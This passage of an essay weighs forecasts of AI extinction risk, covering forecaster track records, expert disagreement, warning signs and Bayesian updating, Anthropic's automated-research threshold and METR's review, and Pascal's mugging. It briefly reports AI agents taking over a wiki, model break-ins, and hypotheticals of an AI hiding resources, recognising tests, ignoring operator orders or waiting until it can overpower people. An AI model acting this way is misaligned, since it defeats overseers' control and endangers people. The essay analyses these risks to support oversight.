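That pattern has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks the danger comes from machines that don't exist yet should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. They also found that the worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to excuse. AI Digest's forecasters made a similar mistake about the public.

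By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
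| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. A single factor of two to four is a fairer measure of their advantage than the product of the four ratios, which is about 65, because the results were not independent. All four came from the same unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models. The olympiad result also slightly overstates the experts' advantage. Forecasters were asked when AI would win gold, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if AI won early, and an early win would always count against the group that expected a longer wait.

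On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. These results therefore don't support a general rule of trusting the experts.

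Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was no sign that the median beat the trend rule.

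### Does being right about 2025 help with 2100?

The accurate short-range forecasters did not agree about the long-range risk, so we can't just adopt their view. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. This is a weak test, because there were only 38 questions and most were not about AI. But it is the only direct test so far, and it gives no reason to trust either camp more on extinction.

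A correlation might appear with more data, because the long-range estimate depends partly on the kind of prediction that can be checked by 2030. Anyone estimating the risk has to judge how soon very capable AI will arrive, and then what it and the people around it will do. The forecasters' record is relevant to the first judgement but almost irrelevant to the second.

The superforecasters' record on the first is poor. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or something that transforms the world as much. LEAP's superforecasters now think AGI is more likely than not to arrive before 2070. The people and the definitions differ, but a change that large suggests the 0.38% was based partly on AGI dates that few superforecasters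 would still defend.

Correcting the dates doesn't remove the disagreement. When the tournament's superforecasters assumed that AI this powerful would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%. That is a third of the figure the AI experts gave without assuming anything about timing. Most of the gap must therefore come from different views about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

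### Two forecasters and a hundred million events

Even a long record might not reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Each predicts a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them, and G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that. G therefore overestimates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000.

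F is plainly the better forecaster, but would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, a common method that takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), F would need around a trillion.

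This is because G's habit hardly ever matters. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those events G loses about a hundredth of a point on the logarithmic score. Averaged over all events, F leads by about a ten-thousandth of a point. Luck makes the score on a single event vary by about 0.3 points. It averages out as forecasts accumulate, but so slowly that we would need about a hundred million of them to detect F's lead.

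These enormous numbers depend heavily on the set-up, in which F and G predict different events and one may get an easier set. If both predict the same events, an election upset lowers both their scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison, so about 100,000 forecasts are enough under the logarithmic score. If all those events are rare, about 1,000 are enough. A simpler check is to count how many of the predicted events happen. If G gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens.

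Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of overestimation undetectable in general. Given enough time, someone could test forecasters on a thousand unlikely floods, coups and factory fires. But Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about extinction by AI, because there are no comparable cases to test forecasters on, and skill at predicting floods might not carry over to predicting extinction.

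A short record can also hide the opposite error, underestimating risk. If 38 independent events each have a true probability of 1%, there is a 68% chance that none of them happens. In that case, a forecaster who gave each event a one-in-a-million chance scores better than one who correctly said 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates severely, and without limit if the forecaster said zero. But the penalty applies only after the event has occurred, and after human extinction nobody would be left to calculate it.

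They also suggest that unsure forecasters report the high end of their range because they fear this penalty. But they acknowledge in a note that a well-designed score rewards people for reporting the average of their range. The average is usually the right answer, for the same reason we had to prefer the arithmetic mean when combining reference classes.

### Who becomes a forecaster, and who profits

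Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that the people who give these estimates are a skewed group. They say that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and that a high estimate of doom has become a way for people who work on safety to show commitment. They think forecasters are skewed too, because many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which could help explain why the experts' estimates were higher. But people who study the danger and find it convincing may also go on to join the movement.

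Selection can lower estimates too. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, so the researchers who remain at AI companies may be unusually relaxed about the danger. People whose salary and reputation depend on AI also have a personal reason to believe it will go well.

The form of the question can matter more than who answers it. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about human extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and one in 15 million in another. The second version used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of rare events. Superforecasters and AI experts are more used to probabilities, so their answers would probably vary less, but nobody has shown that they would vary only a little. The eightfold gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% is much smaller than the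 gap between the public's two answers.

An editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint as Marcus, that talk of all-powerful AI attracts investment, and added that such talk weakens the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to assess risks in public, replies that the editorial questioned the motives of leading scientists without assembling comparable expertise to show that they were wrong. The reply is fair. The editorial's theory is also incomplete, because a company that wants to sell software to hospitals, or to keep regulators away, gains by saying that its products are safe. Since companies can profit from either fear or reassurance, we can't use the profit motive to judge which message is true. Todd's comparison is more useful because it shows that company leaders have lately been only a little too optimistic about what AI can do, though it doesn't test what they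 say about danger.

### What the experts actually disagree about

After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried to find the source of their disagreement. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the worried participants were all experts. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they spent eight weeks on it in the spring of 2023. In that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

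Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding. Both also thought powerful AI was likely, and put the chance of it surpassing people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at around 90%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

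The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement is therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps.

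The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and many of the worried ones came through the effective altruism community or the study's funder, Open Philanthropy. So the study can explain the disagreement but can't show how common either view is.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar diagnosis without recruiting participants. They used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, 19% were about present facts and 11% were about values. For instance, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for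 safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can eventually settle disagreements like these about causes and forecasts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and a language model may misjudge what a speaker left unsaid, but it is encouraging that the results agree with those of the institute's much slower method.

Some experts may not know the arguments for worrying about AI. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool that humans can always switch off, while people in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist. The least worried respondents knew the least about the ideas behind the worry. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

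Learning more about AI safety may make people worry, but it could equally be that worried people are more likely to read about it. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Knowing the arguments also doesn't guarantee that someone judges the risk correctly, and the tournament's superforecasters heard the case for worry for months without being persuaded.

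### A rule for weighing groups that conflict

When groups of forecasters disagree, it makes sense to divide the question into parts and weight each group by its record on each part. For the pace of AI progress over the next few years, a sensible starting point is the recent trend, which individual forecasters have struggled to beat, adjusted with more weight on AI experts' forecasts than on superforecasters'. No group has a record on what happens after powerful AI arrives, so the weights for that part should reflect how convincing you find each group's reasons. People who share the same reasons should count as one opinion, however many there are.

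Applying the rule to the tournament gives an answer between the two medians. Someone who thinks AI experts are right about when powerful AI will arrive, but superforecasters are right about what happens afterwards, should put extinction by 2100 at up to about 1%. Someone who can't decide which group is right about what happens afterwards should put it at about 2%, or a little higher because the AI experts' 3% would probably rise if they too assumed that powerful AI was coming by 2070.

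The gap was much wider in the follow-up study, which asked about existential catastrophe, including outcomes short of extinction. The worried group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If each group is equally likely to be right, the combined estimate is about 10%. Giving the worried group a one-in-five chance of being right still leaves about 4%. An estimate below 1% requires about 96% confidence in the sceptics, and one above 15% requires about 75% confidence in the worried group. Nobody's track record on AI yet justifies 96% confidence, and only the arguments could justify 75%.

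## Recognising when the threat has become real

Nobody's record of forecasting AI is good enough to settle the dispute over extinction in advance, so many people would rather wait for clearer evidence. Waiting makes sense only if the evidence will arrive while people can still act on it.

The change may be too steady to notice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, though no system can yet design and build its own successor unaided. If AI's share of the work rose by two percentage points a month, it would go from a quarter to three-quarters in about two years, but no month would look very different from the one before.

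People also disagree about what they are waiting for. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace, though she calls the 25% fairly arbitrary. A much earlier milestone, adequacy, comes when machines can make any progress at all without people. Farming hasn't reached even that, because combine harvesters would all sit idle without people. People who agree on all the facts could therefore still disagree for years about whether AI had automated its own research.

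The most capable systems are also out of public view. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looks only at released models can see a single jump in ability, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Companies can keep incidents quiet too. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before disclosing it.

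The most convincing evidence that the threat is real may be the harm itself. If an AI behaved well until it was strong enough to overpower people, those who insisted on proof would get it too late to prevent the harm. Tests might give earlier evidence, but Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### What a weak chatbot could show

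Judging the danger by the AI we already have can mislead. The philosopher Luciano Floridi judged it this way in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016). He compared the future of AI to a dark room in which people imagine monsters, and suggested turning on the light. His example of what we would then see was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter that March and removed 16 hours later because it had started praising Hitler. Floridi wrote that Tay worked "no better than kitchen paper", absorbing whatever people sent it. He called this the state of AI at the time, and dismissed true AI, the kind seen in films, as "utterly implausible".

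Floridi was right about Tay, and nobody in 2016 needed to fear a machine takeover in 2017. But Tay was very weak evidence about later decades, because AI in 2016 would have been feeble whether dangerous AI was coming in 2040 or never. Suppose the chance of seeing such a poor chatbot was 99% if dangerous AI was coming in 2040, and 100% if it was never coming. Someone who gave the danger a 10% chance should have lowered that only to 9.9%. Tay was much better evidence about 2017. If there was a 5% chance of seeing a chatbot this crude a year before dangerous AI arrived, someone who gave a 2017 arrival a 1% chance should have lowered that to about 0.05%.

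A system's present weakness is a particularly poor guide to its successors' abilities when progress is exponential. If a system's time horizon is a thousand times too short for some harmful task, ten doublings would close the gap, which would take less than six years at one doubling every seven months. Present weakness is better evidence about the future if there is a reason to expect it to last. Newport's claim that enlarging language models won't produce superintelligence would be such a reason if true, but a chatbot's failure at a task doesn't establish it.

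### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people who wait for an unmistakable sign will not get one. His essay *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

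If each student in a group had acted as readily as a student alone, at least one of the three would have responded in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone responded in only three of the eight groups. They could all see the smoke, so they didn't lack evidence. Yudkowsky thinks people in this position are afraid of looking foolish in front of others who seem calm. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it removes that fear because everyone who hears it knows that it is acceptable to leave.

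Katja Grace (2021), who later led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, takes Yudkowsky to mean that no future development in AI will make everyone know, and know that everyone else knows, that alarm about AGI is no longer embarrassing. If that is right, people who plan to react later would keep waiting while the evidence built up.

Grace disagrees, partly because she thinks fire alarms work in several ways, including by giving cautious people an excuse to leave a building without seeming afraid and by lending authority to the decision to leave. In *Beyond fire alarms* she argues that most of these effects can come gradually, and that some already had for AI. Many people had said publicly that they were worried, and surveys of AI researchers suggested a 5% chance of extinction. She adds that people became cautious about climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, COVID and nuclear weapons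 without any single moment that made worry acceptable. People could also build an alarm for AI if it needs one.

Events since then support Grace's view of embarrassment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 people at AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development deliberately. They included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. People who worry about AI are no longer alone in saying so. But signing a request for ways to slow down doesn't mean the signatories agree on when to use them.

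### If you expect to be alarmed later

Someone who plans to wait for a sign should think about how they would react to it. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith noticed that many people who hadn't been worried about AI became much more worried whenever a company released a striking new model such as GPT-4. That makes sense if the model surprised them. But someone who already expects AI to become far more capable, and knows that seeing it would alarm them, should be partly alarmed now.

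By the rules of probability, your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI will be running a company's research by itself within three years, and you would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't. Your estimate today should then be 11%. If you instead put the risk at 1% today but would raise it to 50% on seeing such a system, you can't consistently think the system has more than a 2% chance of appearing.

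The rule applies only to changes of mind that you would endorse. If you expect a frightening film about AI to make you panic, you have no reason to panic in advance. The rule also allows for large revisions after real surprises. If something happens that you reasonably thought had a one-in-twenty chance, it may be right to change your mind a great deal. Mowshowitz is therefore too strict in thinking that anyone who greatly changed their view after METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration must have made a mistake earlier. He mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but that forecast could have been sensible when Greenblatt made it.

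Repeated revisions in the same direction are more suspicious. A low estimate should mostly fall slightly as time passes and nothing happens, and occasionally rise sharply. Someone who has become more worried after each of the last four major models should ask why their estimate doesn't already allow for the fifth.

### A warning sign as a medical test

How much a warning sign should change your estimate depends on how often it would appear if there were no threat. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of cases where the threat is real and 10% of cases where it isn't, and you initially put the chance of a real threat at 1%. In 1,000 such cases, ten threats are real and eight of them produce the sign, but 99 of the 990 harmless cases produce it too. Only eight of the 107 cases with the sign are real threats, so seeing it should raise your estimate from 1% to about 7%.

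If you start at 10% instead, 80 of the 100 real threats produce the sign, and so do 90 of the 900 harmless cases. The chance of a real threat is then 80 in 170, or 47%.

| Starting estimate | If the sign appears | If it doesn't | If two unrelated signs appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% | 39% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 88% |

The last column assumes that the second sign is as strong as the first and independent of it. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may not be independent. If both companies' training encourages the same recklessness, one cause explains both sets of incidents, and the second set adds much less evidence than the first.

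### Why the two camps read an incident differently

Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the important issues. Clark, writing about the same period, uses the term "warning shots". Both could reason perfectly from the same facts and still disagree like this.

Suppose a sceptic puts the danger at 1% and a worried person puts it at 20%. If they agree that a break-in by AI agents is eight times likelier in a dangerous world than in a safe one, the sceptic should move to 7% and the worried person to 67%. But the sceptic may think that badly isolated tests would lead to break-ins in almost any world, so that the incident is only twice as likely in a dangerous one. The sceptic then moves only to 2%, and the gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 65.

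They may also disagree about which events are relevant. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very concerned about existential risk expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. She proposes measuring how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. Someone who expects that number to stay close to one won't be very alarmed to hear that AI research has sped up.

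It helps if both sides make predictions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

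We would learn little about which of them is right from seeing a laundry-folding robot in 2027, because anyone who expects superintelligence that year should expect the robot too. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be evidence against Kokotajlo's view, but only modest evidence against the view that it is coming soon.

### Anthropic's own alarm

Anthropic has built something like the alarm Grace suggested. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it will handle increasingly dangerous models, includes an early warning threshold for automated research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for its pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two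 did before. Doubling its researchers' productivity is not enough. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the faster progress, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as very low. METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this rating.

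In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled the pace, and that it had not met the threshold. According to a story on Webull, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer captured improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

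In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The risk can be low even if the threshold has been crossed, because the threshold is meant to give an early warning. A company's research can speed up while its models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

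Benchmark scores could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of improving its models twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

On 6 November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Both statements can be true because the policy covers acceleration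 that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

Benchmark scores can show that research has sped up only after the research is done, and including expectations solves that problem. If it takes six months of scores to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled, the company has by then made progress that would have taken a year at the old pace. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check than scores. Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

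### What redaction and revision do to the signal

Although METR reached its own conclusions, Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish, and redacted most of the key evidence from METR's companion assessment. Its stated reason was that the evidence might help other AI developers speed up. This is a serious concern, because publishing a way to accelerate AI research could bring the danger closer. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

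An evaluator may have to accept more redactions in return for better access. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment in October, they saw only its internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR saw far more but could publish much less of it. METR noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

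Redaction makes a warning weaker evidence for anyone who can't see the evidence behind it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a threat is real, and an evaluator raises the alarm in 80% of cases where the threat is real and 10% of cases where it isn't. If you can check the evidence, an alarm should raise your estimate to 47%, as before. If you can't, you might allow a 25% chance that the evaluator has been misled and is 50% likely to raise the alarm whether or not the threat is real. Your estimate should then rise only to 29%.

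A company can also weaken the signal by changing the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a leading lab's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects labs to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it is obviously risky but technically below it. He would still like them to honour a threshold when they think the crossing shouldn't count.

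Suppose a company would redefine away half of the genuine crossings and four-fifths of the false ones, so that it announces a crossing in 40% of real cases and 2% of others. If you initially put the chance of a genuine crossing at 10%, hearing nothing should lower your estimate only to 6.4%, whereas it would fall to 2.4% if the company never moved the threshold. But an announcement should raise it to 69%, because the company had a chance to explain the crossing away and didn't.

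That reasoning applies only partly to Anthropic's announcement in November. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose risks, and some investors will like news that its research is speeding up. Meeting the threshold also does not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, and strengthen its security and alignment tests. Its policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those alone.

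### Observations to watch for

A useful warning sign is much more likely to appear if the threat is real than if it isn't, and it appears early enough for people to respond. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommends that AI companies track the pace of software progress, because a burst of progress could come at the same time that dangerous abilities emerge and existing alignment methods stop working. It is best to write down how likely each sign is, with and without a threat, before it appears, because afterwards it is easy to make an incident fit what you already believed.

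These observations should raise concern:

| Observation | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|
| An AI carries on with a harmful action after its operator clearly forbids it | The order never reached the AI, or a tester was provoking it |
| An AI acquires money, passwords or computing power that its task doesn't need, and hides them | A person was directing it, or a flaw in the scoring rewarded it for doing so |
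| A company's progress stays at twice the old pace for another year and is still speeding up | The earlier period was unusually slow, or the company bought more computing power for experiments |
| An AI company could lose its whole technical staff and barely slow down | The measure covers only tasks that a computer can grade |
| Batteries, materials and robotics all improve several times faster than before | Investment has surged for other reasons |
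| Banks or ministries can no longer work without AI, or overrule it | The failure is temporary, and staff can relearn the work |

Other observations should lower concern, though they can mislead as well:

| Observation | Likely false reassurance |
|---|---|
| 2027 ends without an AI that can replace the best AI researchers, and nobody has slowed development | A company has one and hasn't disclosed it, or it is a year late |
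| More capable models overstep less often, even when they have open access and an impossible task | The models recognise the tests |
| Outside evaluators publish their full evidence and find that AI research is no longer accelerating | The data are several months old |
| AI does far more of the research, but progress stays at the same pace | A shortage of computing power is holding it back, and new data centres will end the shortage |

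An AI ignoring a clear order would be an especially important warning sign, because when Anthropic replayed its own incidents, a note from the operator forbidding the attack stopped Claude Opus 4.7 every time. Much faster progress across several physical technologies would be harder to dismiss as a fault in one test, but that sign would come late. The AI responsible might have been at work for a year or more before the change showed in the figures.

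## Deciding how much fear the estimates support

Anyone unwilling to wait for warning signs has to judge the danger from existing estimates. The simplest way is to multiply the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe.

### From arrival to catastrophe

For the first number, answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. For the second, Freitas-Groff's historical comparisons give about 0.03% or 4%, depending on which average he uses. Carlsmith's premises give about 8% if we assume the systems he worries about will become possible.

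| Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.012% | 0.024%, or 1 in 4,000 |
| 4% | 1.6% | 3.2%, or 1 in 31 |
| 8% | 3.2% | 6.4%, or 1 in 16 |

Rounded, the results for 2100 are 0.02%, 3% and 6%. Each is the chance that AGI arrives by 2100 and causes a catastrophe, either by then or later. The chance of a catastrophe before 2100 is somewhat lower, because AGI that arrived in 2095 might not cause one until 2120.

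The inputs also cover somewhat different AI systems and outcomes. The panel's AGI has to outperform most professionals in every office job, while Carlsmith's systems need only beat the best people at some tasks that bring power. Freitas-Groff's two figures are for extinction, but Carlsmith's 8% also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. If one in five of the outcomes Carlsmith counts killed everyone, the bottom row would imply a 1.3% chance of extinction, less than the row above it.

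The result depends far more on the chance of catastrophe given AGI than on when AGI arrives. If AGI were certain by 2100, every result in the last column would rise by only a quarter, whereas going from the lowest risk to the highest multiplies the result by about 270. Carlsmith's own total also ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high credences for his premises, and he says his central estimate drifts between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

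Someone who can't choose between the rows should average them, weighting each by how likely they think it is to be right. The average stays low only if they are very confident in the lowest estimate. For example, someone who gives the top row a 90% chance of being right and splits the remaining 10% equally between the other two gets an estimate of 0.5% for 2100, about twenty times the top row's figure.

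### Risks that people already guard against

Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100.

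Price suggests a stricter standard for AI. Airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species. Even the lowest result in the table is about 2,400 times that limit. The comparison is loose, though, because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and AGI would arrive once.

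Road deaths are easier to compare. Around 40,000 people a year die on American roads, out of a population of about 340 million, so an American's chance of dying that way over 75 years is a little under 1%. Governments respond with driving tests, speed limits and seat-belt laws. The middle result for AI is nearly four times the road risk, and the lowest is about a fortieth of it.

People also guard against much smaller risks. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and governments pay astronomers to look for such asteroids. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flying hours, and pilots plan for a failure before every take-off. The lowest AI estimate is hundreds of times higher than the asteroid risk, but it is much less well founded.

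AI would not be the only large danger this century. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade. For events that killed at least 10%, it gives a rate of about 0.2% a year, or about a 14% chance of another by 2100. Humanity recovered from all of these events, which is a good reason to treat a 3% chance of extinction as worse than a 14% chance of another such event.

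### Pascal's mugging

If a big enough harm makes a tiny probability matter, anyone could demand anything by threatening something bad enough. Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that this is true. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 happy days against a loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

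Almost everyone thinks Pascal has made a mistake, but it is hard to find a rule that avoids it. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the devil offers someone with a year to live a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead, and immediate death otherwise. He then keeps offering ten times as many years for a slightly lower chance. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of survival is less than one in a billion trillion. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas conclude that every theory of decision is either reckless in this way or so timid that it sometimes turns down a small chance however large the reward, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper.

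One remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* recommends. Any cut-off seems arbitrary, but Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues for having one on the grounds that our evidence is often too coarse to tell very small probabilities apart. That doesn't justify rounding the AI estimates down to zero, because evidence too coarse to tell 0.02% from zero may also be too coarse to rule out 4%.

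*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposes a cautious boundary of one in a million. People routinely take precautions against risks at or above that level, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. The lowest AI result is 240 in a million. A sceptic who thinks such estimates are inflated could divide it by 100 and it would still be above the boundary. Dividing by 1,000 would put it below, but the middle result would still be above. Most people who work on AI safety give much higher figures. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that a number of them, when asked about extinction within a decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%.

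*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* objects that this compares the wrong probability with the boundary. Suppose God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. You should keep your wallet even though the chance of hell is 50%, because the chance that paying him makes any difference is minute. So a high risk of catastrophe justifies a precaution only if the precaution has a reasonable chance of working.

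This is right, and it makes the charge harder to dismiss when it is applied to individuals. If 10,000 researchers together cut a 3.2% risk by a tenth, each lowers it by about one part in three million, which is below the boundary. But the same is true of a single vote in a large election, or of one inspector's work on air safety. It makes more sense to judge the joint effort, which in this example lowers the risk by about one part in 300. A commenter on the post adds that safety work can backfire, so a fair estimate has to subtract the chance of making things worse.

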